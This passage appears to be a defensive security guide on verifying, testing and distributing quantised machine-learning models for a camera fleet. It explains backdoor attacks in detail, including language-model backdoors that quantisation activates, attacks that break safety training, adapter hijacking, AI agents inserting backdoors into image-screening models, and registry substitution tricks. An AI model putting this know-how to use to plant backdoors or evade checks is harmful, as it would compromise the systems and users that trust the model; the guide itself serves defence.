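For k = 300, this is 1 − 0.049, or about 95%. A verifier who never repeats a block needs 258 checks for the same confidence. If the attacker altered only one block, the verifier would need to check 950 different blocks, and checking all 1,000 would take little more work.

Real models have many more blocks. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million of the larger blocks that GGUF uses. If an attacker changed 100 of them, about 810,000 checks would give a 95% chance of finding one. The verifier also has to confirm that the source weights for those blocks are genuine, which means downloading all 14 GB anyway, because an ordinary digest covers the whole source file. Sampling can catch widespread tampering, such as a converter that used the wrong source model, but it's poorly suited to detecting an attack on a few chosen weights.

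### Attacks that re-derivation cannot catch

Re-derivation tests whether someone converted the stated inputs honestly. It gives no warning when the inputs themselves are malicious.

The source weights may already contain a backdoor, including one designed to appear only after quantisation. An honest conversion reproduces it exactly, so testing before release has to look for it. A dishonest converter could also choose calibration text that damages the model in a particular way, then publish the imatrix and its digest, and the rebuilt file would still match the distributed one. It would also match if the converter openly listed a malicious prompt template among the inputs.

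If the converter also made the 16-bit file, the verifier has to trace that step back to the publisher's signed weights too. Liu and Tsai did this for one model and got an identical file.

Their evidence is also limited to language models that llama.cpp converted on ordinary processors. They didn't test conversion tools that run on graphics processors, and the company's camera models use other formats. Before relying on re-derivation, a team would have to run its own converter on two machines and compare the files.

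### What provenance records hold and who vouches for them

Re-deriving a conversion requires a record of all its inputs. Many software teams already write such records using in-toto, an open framework for documenting the steps that produce a piece of software. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes the three parts of an in-toto statement: the subject, which identifies a file by its digest; the predicate type, which gives the kind of claim; and the predicate, which contains the claim. For the gateway model, the subject would be the 4-bit file, and the predicate would list the source weights, the converter and its settings.

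SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing software builds, uses this structure to record how a file was built. Usually the build service creates and signs the record, so a customer has to trust that service to report its own work correctly. SLSA's general fields can hold an imatrix and compiler settings, but Liu and Tsai point out that publishers don't have to record either. They propose a version for quantised models that makes both mandatory.

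A bill of materials lists what a product contains, usually according to the publisher. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe machine-learning models, their datasets and the software they depend on. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, the camera company can search its bills of materials for every package that includes it. The list doesn't show that a particular conversion was faithful. SPDX has a separate format for build records.

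A draft submitted to the IETF comes closer to what a verifier needs. It records digests of the source weights, the quantised file and the quantisation tool, along with the error allowed in each layer. But an outsider can't work out from the tool's digest how to build an equivalent tool for another processor, and an attacker could keep targeted changes within the allowed error. One person submitted the draft, and the IETF has not adopted it.

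As with a signed test score, a signature on any of these records doesn't make the record true. A dishonest converter can sign a record that lists the right source weights and attach it to a file made from different ones. Kainan and Hershman add that the signer may have left something out.

### Letting hardware vouch for the conversion

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose relying on hardware instead of the word of whoever runs the conversion. Atlas is a research system from Intel Labs that documents a model's path from training data to deployment. If the company used it for a conversion, the process would work as follows:

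1. Software on the build machine computes digests of the source weights and other inputs and checks them against known good values.
2. The conversion runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep the machine's operator from interfering.
3. The software computes the digest of the finished file and signs a record of the inputs, the output and the steps, using a key generated in the TEE.
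4. The record also includes the digests of the records for its inputs, which creates a chain back to the training run.
5. An append-only log, built on Sigstore's, stores the record.

A customer can then check the signatures and digests, the hardware's report on the build machine, and the chain of earlier steps. The customer no longer has to trust the cloud provider or model registry to be honest, but still has to trust the hardware, the log's operator and whoever decides which software is acceptable. The design doesn't cover physical attacks on the machine or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. The hardware also can't detect flaws in an approved conversion program.

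Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests by Spoczynski and colleagues. They tested two fairly small fine-tuning jobs and did not measure a conversion. They also mention that support for attesting graphics processors is limited, which matters for converters that use them.

Records like these need somebody to act on them. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a checkpoint that decides whether to allow, quarantine or block a model before it enters a trusted system. The publisher would supply training claims, such as which data, code and software versions it used, as signed in-toto statements. A separate set of release claims, written as a CycloneDX bill of materials, would cover:

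- the model's name, version and digest
- whether its file format is safe to load
- whether it contains custom code
- the results of malware scans
- a summary of basic tests
- the permissions it needs, such as network access

The proposed lists don't specifically mention a quantisation recipe or an imatrix, so a team would have to add them. Some details, including compiler versions, would appear only as digests, which a verifier could use to confirm a guess but not to read the settings. Tan and colleagues make the proposal in a position paper and have not yet tested the checkpoint.

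### Choosing how to convert a model

A company has three practical options.

| Option | What the company needs | Whom or what it trusts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert in-house | The signed source weights and a fixed version of the converter | Its own staff and build machine | An attacker on the build machine alters the output |
| Require a re-derivable conversion | The supplier's source weights, full recipe, imatrix, converter version and build settings | Whoever repeats the conversion | Honest conversions don't match |
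| Accept an attested build | The hardware's report, the signed record and a list of approved converters | The hardware and the approved converter | Either one has a flaw |

Converting in-house is usually the best choice when the full-precision weights are available. The team verifies the publisher's signature, runs the conversion and signs the result with its own key. It should pin the build by fixing the exact converter, compiler and settings, and keep a record of them with the model. Liu and Tsai converted models of up to 14 billion parameters on one Apple computer and one workstation, so the hardware need not be expensive.

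This still leaves the build machine as a single point of attack. The team can reduce the risk by running each conversion on a second machine with a different administrator and releasing the model only if the digests match. With three camera types and monthly releases, that would mean 72 conversions a year instead of 36.

A reproducible conversion makes more sense when the supplier has expertise in choosing recipes and calibration data. A customer that repeats the whole conversion could use its own copy instead of the supplier's, so the approach mainly saves work when one independent party repeats the conversion and many customers rely on the result. The free tool ggufpacker already packages the inputs for GGUF files and publishes signed results from repeated conversions.

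An attested build is the fallback when the customer can't repeat the conversion, for example because a chip vendor keeps its converter secret or a graphics processor gives slightly different results each time. Liu and Tsai also reserve attestation for such cases. If the supplier can provide neither a repeatable conversion nor an attested one, the customer is relying on the supplier's word and should test the file as an unknown model.

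### Comparing weights when there are no records

Many models arrive with no useful records, but a team can still compare their weights with those of known models to find out where they probably came from.

Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit, released in April 2026, checks whether two models share an origin. It first compares their designs. If that is inconclusive, it calculates five measures from the weights, including how each model arranges words relative to one another and how closely individual weights match, and combines them into a score from 0 to 1. It treats a score above 0.70 as evidence of a common origin. The tool can also search a database of about 150 base models for the closest match.

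Cisco tested its open-source toolkit for verifying model lineage on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones. The toolkit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives its precision as 98.1% and its recall as 94.6%, which correspond to one false match and three missed relationships. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised copy. Cisco attributes the errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers.

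Cisco states that the tool's first stage can classify two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, but warns that separately trained models often share the same architecture. A team should therefore check the weight measures before accepting a match.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights. Inside each layer of a typical language model, one matrix, W_in, feeds a row of hidden units, and another, W_out, combines their results. The order of the units doesn't affect the output, so someone can shuffle them and adjust both matrices to match without changing the model's answers. A direct comparison of weights then finds little in common with the original. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tested this on fine-tuned versions of four well-known models, and a standard measure of weight similarity lost more than 93% of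 its signal in every case. One of the Cisco tool's five measures is similar to that one. The other four may be less affected, but Cisco doesn't report a test against shuffling.

Thakur and Khoury avoid the problem by using the product M = W_out × W_in, which shuffling leaves unchanged because its effects on the two matrices cancel out. They subtract a pattern that appears in all trained models of this type, then compare what remains. Copies score close to 1 and unrelated models close to 0. In tests on small language models, 8-bit and 6-bit copies scored 0.999. The method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, and it can't show which came first.

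Another approach is to compare how models behave. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives models 250 fixed questions and compares the words to which each model assigns the highest probability. An 8-bit copy scored 0.92 for similarity to its original. 4-bit copies scored 0.82 to 0.85, but two different models scored as high as 0.81 against each other. That gap is too small to identify a 4-bit file with much confidence.

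Even a near-perfect score can't show that a conversion was faithful. Quantisation slightly alters almost every weight, and if the score barely changes as a result, it is unlikely to change much when an attacker alters the weights for one word. Comparing weights could reveal that the volunteer's 4-bit file came from an entirely different model, but the team would still need to repeat the conversion to rule out a small, deliberate change.

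## Testing the device model for backdoors before release

The release team has to test the model for backdoors in the exact form that the cameras will run, because neither a valid signature nor a faithful conversion rules one out.

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. A well-made backdoor has a success rate near 100% and barely changes clean accuracy, so a normal accuracy test doesn't reveal it.

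### How a backdoor gets into a model

The oldest way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the training images and changes their labels, so the model learns to give the wrong label when the trigger appears, as well as learning its normal task. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) used this method as the first stage of a larger attack in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*. They put a small white square in the corner of 1% of the images in three standard collections of handwritten digits, everyday objects and German traffic signs. They trained three types of model on each collection, and all nine models followed the trigger in more than 99.7% of cases. Someone who supplies photos for the camera model could do the same by adding a jacket pattern to some of them and labelling those photos "no person".

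An attacker who has the finished weights doesn't need the training data to add a backdoor. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, an attack on phone models that makes a writable copy of a read-only model and calculates new values for selected weights without training. The altered model can carry a backdoor and still work normally on ordinary inputs. Huang and colleagues give no success rates for TYPHON and point out that finding the right weights to change is difficult.

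AI agents can now do some of the work of inserting backdoors. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), they edited the weights of models that interpret images. One agent, running on Opus 5.5, put a backdoor into ShieldGemma 2, which screens images for unsafe content. After quantisation to 8 or 4 bits, the trigger still worked every time, and the model's agreement with the unedited version on ordinary inputs was at least 0.98 out of 1.

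A third type of attack adds new operations to the model without changing its existing weights. Every model file describes a computation graph, which sets out the mathematical operations and the path data takes through them. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) added a second path from the input to the output. A small neural network on this path checks the input for the trigger. If it detects the trigger, a few further operations replace the model's answer with the attacker's. Li and colleagues give the example of a smart camera that reports trespassers but ignores anyone carrying the trigger object.

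Thirty people took 12 photos each to test the attack, some with a trigger object and some without. The trigger network detected an alert icon on a phone screen in 89.3% of the photos that contained one, a face mask in 73.2% and a handwritten letter in 58.1%. The paper's headline success rate of 93.5% is higher because it also includes photos without the icon that the network correctly ignored. Adding the path to five well-known image models lowered their accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and slowed them by less than two milliseconds per image.

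Li and colleagues then tried to replace the models inside 116 Android apps. Of these, 54 still ran normally with the altered model. Another 34 were safe because they checked for repackaging, and the remaining 28 used formats or inputs that the prototype couldn't handle.

Later attacks are harder to see. According to Huang and colleagues, MalModel hides a malicious payload in the model's parameters. BARWM leaves the model's structure unchanged and uses nearly invisible triggers that differ from image to image.

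### Backdoors that quantisation switches on

Some backdoors do nothing until somebody quantises the full-precision model. They are possible because quantisation rounds many different weights to the same value. If a converter rounds to whole numbers, 10.8 and 11.2 both become 11, so an attacker can change a weight from one to the other without affecting the quantised model.

In the second stage of their attack, Ma and colleagues used this freedom to retrain their nine backdoored models to ignore the white square at full precision. They kept the weights within ranges that would round to the same numbers as before. The full-precision models then gave the attacker's result for about 1% or less of the images with the square, which is the normal error rate of a model without a backdoor.

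They next converted the models to 8-bit whole numbers with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for phones and small devices, now called LiteRT. The attack's success rate rose to between 98.8% and 100%, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of that of an 8-bit model without the backdoor. Google's team confirmed that changing the toolkit's settings wouldn't stop the attack, because the weakness is general to quantisation after training.

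*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a language model that activates when the model is quantised to a GGUF format. These formats had seemed harder to attack because the attacker can't calculate exactly which changes will survive the search for each block's scale, but approximate ranges are enough. The attacker doesn't need to control the conversion, so an honest volunteer who quantises the published model can activate the backdoor unknowingly.

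Quantisation alone triggers the bad behaviour, which then appears in response to ordinary requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in a common 4-bit format. Egashira and colleagues made a separate model for each of the three attacks. The last row is for the model that writes insecure code.

| Measure | Original model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit |
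|---|---|---|---|
| Code samples with no security flaw detected | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 65.9% | 65.7% | 64.6% |

At full precision, the first attacked model looks safer than the original, which could lead a team to choose it. A single attack can also work on several formats. When Egashira and colleagues targeted nine GGUF formats at once, between 24% and 86% of answers mentioned McDonald's, depending on the format. In another test, they attacked the safety training of four smaller chat models. The 4-bit versions complied with harmful requests in 75% to 94% of cases, compared with 6% to 20% for the original models.

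Researchers have since found further variants. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the attack to language-model agents that use software tools. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), the attacker supplies only an adapter (small add-on weights) and doesn't need to change the base model or the quantisation method, or know which settings the victim will use. A team that tests the base model and approves adapters separately would never run the combination that misbehaves.

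An attacker who controls the conversion can also add a backdoor. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) concerns backdoors inserted during quantisation through the choice of rounding. Repeating the conversion with a clean tool would expose this tampering.

### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code on the machine that opens them, regardless of what their weights do. Pickle files, the traditional format of the machine-learning framework PyTorch, are one example. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe a similar problem in Keras, another framework. Keras lets developers add small custom functions, called Lambda layers, and loading one can run code. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode, but they still load files from older versions unsafely, so an attacker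 can bypass the protection by supplying an old-style file.

Such code could steal the signing key or alter every later release if it ran on the camera company's build machine. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that models exploiting the same weakness were still appearing a year later.

Developers also keep using files that scanners have already flagged. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* traced 16,977 flagged models from Hugging Face and found that public code on GitHub referred to 22.1% of them. One of these models, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads. The recurring code patterns around the flagged models showed no sign that developers checked where a model came from.

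Counts of dangerous files vary widely. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, cite a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. The larger figure of 16,977 covers several kinds of suspected weakness, including unsafe operations and altered model structures, so it isn't a count of confirmed attacks.

### Five tests before release

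The team should start with the tests that don't require running the model, because just opening an unsafe file may cause harm. The later tests take longer and their results are less certain.

| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check the file format | Files that can run code when opened | Backdoors in the weights |
| Compare the computation graph with the approved one | Added paths and operations | Changed weights |
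| Run the exact quantised file on a camera | Faulty conversions, and bad behaviour on ordinary inputs | Rare triggers |
| Compare it with the full-precision model | Behaviour that quantisation changes, if a test input brings it out | Backdoors active in both versions |
| Search for triggers | Some small, fixed patterns | Many other triggers, and some small patterns too |

The company would run these tests on each of the 36 files it releases a year. It should record the digest of each file it tests and sign only that file. Otherwise someone could substitute another file between testing and release.

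### Checking the format and the graph

The safest rule is to accept only file formats that store data and can't run code, such as safetensors for weights. Scanning pickle files for malicious code is less reliable. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* cites research in which disguised code got past PickleScan, a common scanner. It also cites work in which a malicious configuration file ran code although the model file was unchanged, so the scan has to cover the whole package.

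If a model is available only as a pickle file, the team can open it on an isolated machine with no keys or network connection, export the weights to a safer format, and then discard the machine. Smith and Ingram also recommend isolated testing and turning on the safe-loading options that many AI libraries offer. The team should reject old Keras files, since safe mode may not apply to them.

The team checks the graph by listing the operations in the converted file and comparing them with those in a version it has approved. This should expose the DeepPayload attack, because the altered graph has an extra path from the input to the output, with its own image-resizing step and neural network. Li and colleagues did not try to hide that path from an inspector.

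Converters often merge or rename operations, so comparing the converted file with the original design would show many harmless differences. The approved graph should instead come from a trusted conversion with the same version of the converter. If a downloaded model has no approved graph, the team can compare the model with the published design and ask the supplier to explain anything extra.

Comparing the model's graph with the expected one does not check the values of the weights. Poisoned training, TYPHON and the quantisation attacks can all leave the graph exactly as the team expects.

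### Testing the exact file on the camera

The next test runs the quantised file on a real camera of the right type, with the same software that the fleet uses. A simulation on a desktop computer can be faster and is useful for experiments, but it isn't the same program, so it can't replace this final test. When Ma and colleagues ran 8-bit models on an ordinary PC during their attack, a single pass through the training data took more than 83 hours because the processor didn't directly support the necessary arithmetic. They wrote an emulator that cut this to about two minutes.

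This test easily catches the attacks in *Mind the Gap* if the team measures the behaviour each attack changes. Given 100 ordinary requests, the 4-bit model built to refuse would refuse about 24, compared with one or two at full precision. The model built to mention McDonald's would probably do so in the first few answers. A team that ran only the general knowledge test would see the insecure-code model's score fall by about one point, which looks like a normal effect of quantisation.

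The site gateways' language model writes reports for the guards, so its test should check whether the model leaves out alerts, adds unexpected content or refuses to summarise certain events. The test should use the prompt template and any adapter that the gateways will use.

A trigger that rarely appears is much harder to find. Suppose the camera model misbehaves on one input in a million. The probability that at least one of n random test images contains the trigger is

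1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

With 10,000 images, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is about 1%. The team would need about 3 million images to raise that chance to 95%. One camera processing ten images a second would take three and a half days to run them, and 20 cameras would take about four hours. That computing time is manageable, but collecting and labelling 3 million varied images is a much larger job.

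The same rate matters far more once the model is in use. If each of the 10,000 cameras analyses one image a second, the fleet processes 864 million images a day. A trigger that occurs once in a million images would appear 864 times a day.

A careful attacker would choose a trigger that almost never appears by chance, such as a particular drawing on a jacket. Testing won't reveal the backdoor if none of the images contain the trigger, however many there are. The team can improve its chances by photographing people with unusual clothes, stickers, signs and phone screens, but it can't cover every possible pattern. Ten thousand tests without a failure show, with about 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 images of the kind tested. That limit doesn't apply to images an attacker has prepared.

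### Comparing the two versions of the model

The team can run the same inputs through the full-precision model and the quantised file, then examine every case where the answers differ. Software engineers call this differential testing. It is more sensitive than comparing two accuracy scores, because newly wrong answers and newly correct ones can cancel out in a score. Using the same inputs for both also reduces the effect of chance. With 2,000 random test images, chance alone can easily move an accuracy score by a percentage point, which is about as much as the DeepPayload attack lowered it.

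*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing a model's behaviour before and after quantisation, with extra attention to the parts of an answer that matter for security. In the gateway's reports, these would include camera numbers, times and the number of alerts. The paper leaves the design and testing of such detectors to future work, so it does not show that the approach works as a defence.

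Quantisation changes some answers even in models without a backdoor, so the team needs to know how many changes to expect. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, quantisation changed the accuracy of nine such models by at most 0.06 percentage points. Accuracy rose or fell by 0.18 to 0.46 points in eight of the nine models with a dormant backdoor. An unusually large change might therefore be a warning sign, although the experiments covered only nine models of each kind and an attacker could try to make the change smaller.

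If a supplier's version of a model stops working after a conversion such as quantisation but the original base model still works, the team should also ask what the supplier changed. In *TrojanMaxxing*, quantisation often ruined the edited models while the unedited ones kept working. At 4 bits, a version of ShieldGemma edited by Mythos 5.2 labelled every image as safe. An edited version of PaliGemma, a model for reading text in images, still followed its trigger in 96% of cases at 4 bits, but its agreement with the unedited model on ordinary inputs fell to 0.39.

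Testing a model in several quantisation formats may help show whether a problem depends on one of them. But one attack worked in nine GGUF formats at once, so a dangerous model can behave badly in all the formats tested. An ordinary backdoor from poisoned training may also behave the same way at every precision, in which case the full-precision and quantised versions would agree even on an image that contains the trigger.

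### Searching for an unknown trigger

Some detectors try to work out the trigger from the model itself. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches, for each possible answer, for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer when the pattern is added to any image. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model may have a backdoor. The search time grows with the number of possible answers, so it would be fairly quick for a camera model that chooses between "person" and "no person". Language models can give far too many answers for the same approach to work directly.

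Ma and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on their nine models, using a plain white square trigger that should have been easy to find. When the backdoor was dormant at full precision, the method passed eight models as clean. It flagged the ninth but identified the wrong target. After quantisation activated the backdoor, the method flagged only four of the nine. Two other detectors, ABS and MNTD, also failed on the quantised models.

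More recent results are no better. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five detection methods on image models with an ordinary backdoor. The overall detection rate was 20% at full precision and 0% at 8 bits, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in a traffic-sign model but not in one trained on everyday objects.

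The fall from 20% to 0% may amount to only two detections, because the study tested five methods on two image datasets. Three of the methods look for traces of poisoned or triggered images, but the published procedure gave the detectors only clean images, so those three had little chance of success at any precision. The study is better evidence that a backdoor survives quantisation than that quantisation defeats good detectors.

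Device formats such as TensorFlow Lite also make Neural Cleanse harder to use, because they don't calculate the gradients it needs. Gradients measure how a small change in the input would affect the output. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) presented a tool that automatically converted 92.6% of 244 TensorFlow Lite models back into a form that calculates gradients. The researchers built it to show how attackers could exploit phone models, but a release team could use the same approach for testing. The team should then try any suspected trigger on the original device file, because the reconstructed model may not behave identically.

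Another method, STRIP, checks inputs while the model is in use. It makes several copies of an image, blends each with other content and runs the model on all of them. An ordinary image should produce varied answers, whereas one with a strong trigger tends to produce the same answer each time. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this separated triggered images from clean ones on a quantised model. STRIP can't clear a model before release because it can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger. It also takes a lot of computation, since 20 altered copies require 20 extra runs of the model for every image.

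For a high-risk site, Verma and Patel suggest using several models or layers of decision-making, so that one compromised model can't determine the result on its own. The gateway could run a second person detector on a sample of the cameras' images and report disagreements. This helps only if the second model comes from a different source, since two models built from the same poisoned base might share a backdoor.

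### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A dormant backdoor depends on weights the attacker has set carefully, so small random changes before quantisation can disrupt it. Ma and colleagues found that adding random noise to the full-precision weights removed their backdoor. Egashira and colleagues found the same for GGUF, but the right amount of noise depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-3B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 restored the original level of code security without much loss of quality. For Llama 3.1-8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 noticeably damaged the model.

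Egashira and colleagues chose these amounts of noise by trying different levels and measuring the harmful behaviour. A release team doesn't know what harmful behaviour to measure, or whether the model has any. It could add as much noise as its accuracy target allows, but couldn't confirm that this was enough. It should also record the exact noise it used, or nobody will be able to repeat the conversion.

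Newer proposals try to repair the model more precisely. *ReQOR* (2026) is meant for teams that don't know whether a model is compromised or which attack was used. It observes how quantisation changes the model's internal calculations on harmless inputs, then tries to correct those changes. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) treats the harmful effect of quantisation like a learned task and tries to subtract it from the weights.

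These repairs target backdoors that quantisation activates, so a team can't rely on them against ordinary backdoors from poisoned training. Each repair also produces a new file, which has to go through all five tests again.

### Who has the access these attacks need?

Huang and colleagues argue that many published attacks on phone models depend on access that attackers rarely have. Users normally control what their phone's camera or microphone records, so an outsider can't easily present a trigger. The installed model is usually read-only and can't be trained further. An attacker can extract a model from their own phone and alter it, but still has to get the altered copy onto other people's phones. A simple check for repackaging can block one way of distributing altered copies, as it did in the 34 apps that resisted DeepPayload.

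The objection is weaker for security cameras. A camera records whoever walks past it, so an intruder can present a trigger just by wearing it. The intruder would still need a backdoored model on the camera, and breaking into cameras one at a time would be slow in a fleet of 10,000.

A compromised publisher or converter faces none of these obstacles, because either can add the backdoor before the company signs the file. A single release would then deliver the backdoor to the whole fleet.

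The release team should therefore test most thoroughly when it knows least about who made the model. The format, graph and device tests may be enough for a routine monthly release of a model that the company trained on its own data and converted on two separate machines. If the model is a volunteer's 4-bit file with no records, even all five tests could miss a trigger that the volunteer chose. The company can avoid that risk by converting the publisher's signed weights itself.

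## Passing models through registries and gateways

After the release team tests and signs a package, it passes through a registry and a gateway before reaching the cameras, and either can deliver a different file. Someone may point the model's name at another file, register an abandoned account name, steal a registry password or alter a gateway's stored copy.

### Registering an abandoned name

Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's account name and a model name, such as "ExampleLab/person-detector". Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 security research team, demonstrated in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then upload another model under the old name, and every program that fetched the model by name would receive the new file.

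If the publisher deleted the account, downloads fail until somebody claims the name, so users notice a problem. If the publisher first moved its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and programs keep working. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same programs receive the attacker's model without interruption, so users get no warning.

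Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that run models for customers. Both offered Hugging Face models whose publishers' accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of these abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When they deployed the models, the code ran and gave them access to the environment serving the model. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited permissions. On Azure, they gained the model endpoint's permissions, which could give an attacker a foothold in a customer's systems.

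They also found thousands of open-source projects that used names an attacker could claim, and several models with such names in the catalogue of Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site. A company can therefore receive a substituted model without contacting Hugging Face directly.

Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. A daily scan could still miss a name that an attacker claims within hours of it becoming available. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed.

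### Intercepting an upload

An attacker can also substitute a model before it reaches the registry. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, from June 2026, describes a flaw in Google's Python software for uploading models to Vertex AI. If the user didn't choose a storage bucket, the software generated a predictable bucket name and didn't check who owned the bucket. An attacker could create a bucket with that name first, receive the victim's upload and replace the model with one that ran code on Google's servers.

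The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. Google fixed the flaw, and users need version 1.148.0 or later. Unit 42 saw no real attacks.

The attacker never logged in to the victim's account, so better passwords would not have helped. The team would have detected the substitution if it had signed the model before uploading it and had the server check the signature before loading it.

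### Downloading from other machines

Peer-to-peer systems spread the work of distribution by letting machines download pieces of a file from each other. If the cameras at a site shared version 12 this way, each would act as a small gateway. Dragonfly is a widely used open-source peer-to-peer system. Płatek and Alws (2023) reviewed it for the security company Trail of Bits in *DragonFly2 Security Assessment* and found several ways to substitute files.

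Dragonfly's central manager issued certificates to the machines in the network without checking that a machine owned the IP address it requested a certificate for, so one machine could pose as any other. Dragonfly also transferred very small files over unencrypted HTTP, and one of its import functions didn't check digests. Another flaw let a machine read and write files anywhere on another machine's disk, so an attacker could replace the Dragonfly program.

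The less obvious flaw is that the digests relied on MD5, an old hash function for which an attacker can construct two different files with the same digest. Dragonfly split each file into pieces, computed an MD5 digest of each piece, and then applied SHA-256 to the list of results. Two such files would produce identical lists and therefore the same final SHA-256 value, so the stronger function added no protection.

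The attacker has to create both files, because matching the MD5 digest of somebody else's existing file is still impractical. A stranger therefore couldn't use this method to replace the company's model. But a dishonest contractor who converts the model could prepare a harmless file for the release tests and a backdoored file with the same MD5 digest for distribution. Checking the complete file against a SHA-256 digest in the signed manifest would reveal the substitution.

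INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published notices of two of the flaws in September 2025. *CVE-2025-59353* (2025) covers the certificates and *CVE-2025-59354* (2025) covers MD5. Both list version 2.1.0 as the fixed version.

### Requesting "camera-model:latest"

A tag is a label such as "latest" that a registry can move from one version to another. Suppose a site's gateway requests "camera-model:latest" every night. Version 12 is the approved model, and its digest begins with 7c1e. An attacker steals a registry password, uploads a model that ignores people in a certain jacket, and moves the tag to it. The new model's digest begins with a94b.

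1. The gateway requests "camera-model:latest".
2. The registry looks up the tag and replies that the file's digest is a94b….
3. The gateway downloads the file, computes a94b… and finds that the two values match.
4. The gateway stores the file and offers it to the site's 250 cameras.

The check showed only that the download was complete, because the registry supplied both the file and the expected digest.

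Now suppose the company's release service sends the gateway a signed manifest that gives the digest 7c1e…. The gateway requests "camera-model" by that digest instead of by tag. If the registry sends the attacker's file, the gateway computes a94b…, discards the file and raises an alarm. The cameras keep running their current model.

The table compares three ways of checking what the registry sends. The signature check in the middle column accepts any model the release team has signed.

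| What the registry sends | Tag only | Tag and signature | Pinned digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| The attacker's model | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Version 9, which the team signed last year | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Nothing | No update | No update | No update |

The pinned digest has to reach the gateway by a route that someone with the registry password can't tamper with. The digest also has to cover the whole package, so Kliukovkin defines it as a digest of the list of file digests.

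For models on Hugging Face, Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning a commit, a saved version of the publisher's folder. Git, the system behind these folders, computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so the new owner of an abandoned name shouldn't be able to supply different files under the old identifier, and the download should fail. They also advise companies to scan important models and then copy them to their own storage, and to search their code for model names, including in default settings and comments.

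### Four places to check a model

When a model is uploaded, a registry can verify the publisher's signature and confirm that the account has the right to use the model's name. A thief with a stolen password then also needs the signing key. Checks at upload can't detect whether someone later moves a tag or alters the stored file.

The company can check an outside model again when it copies the model into its own registry, a step called mirroring. Slow tests suit this step because no device is waiting for the file. The checkpoint that Tan and colleagues propose would fit here. In their worked case, a team downloads a model that has no signer's identity and uses a format that can run code when opened. The checkpoint quarantines the model and records what is missing, such as a signature or a safer file format.

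A third opportunity is admission, when a cluster decides whether to start a program. Kubernetes, the software that runs many clusters, lets operators add rules that inspect a program's description at this point. A rule might refuse any container image (a program packaged with its files) that lacks a valid signature.

Admission rules check the description, not the model's files. In KServe, the description gives only an address for a model in a storage bucket or on Hugging Face, and the download program fetches the files after the cluster approves the description. A rule could look up the file's digest at admission, but the owner of the address could still change the file before the download starts.

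Kliukovkin compares four ways to deliver a model in KServe. An admission rule can tie the approved reference to the delivered bytes in only two of them.

| Delivery path | What fetches the model | Copy kept for the next start? | Can admission rules cover the files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model image in a helper container | The cluster's container software | Yes | Yes |
| Model image mounted as a read-only folder | The cluster's container software | Yes | Yes |
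| Model image fetched by KServe | KServe's download program | No | No |
| Files in a bucket or on Hugging Face | KServe's download program | No | No |

The "yes" answers in the last column apply only if the reference includes a digest. Current tools also need extra configuration to examine a mounted image.

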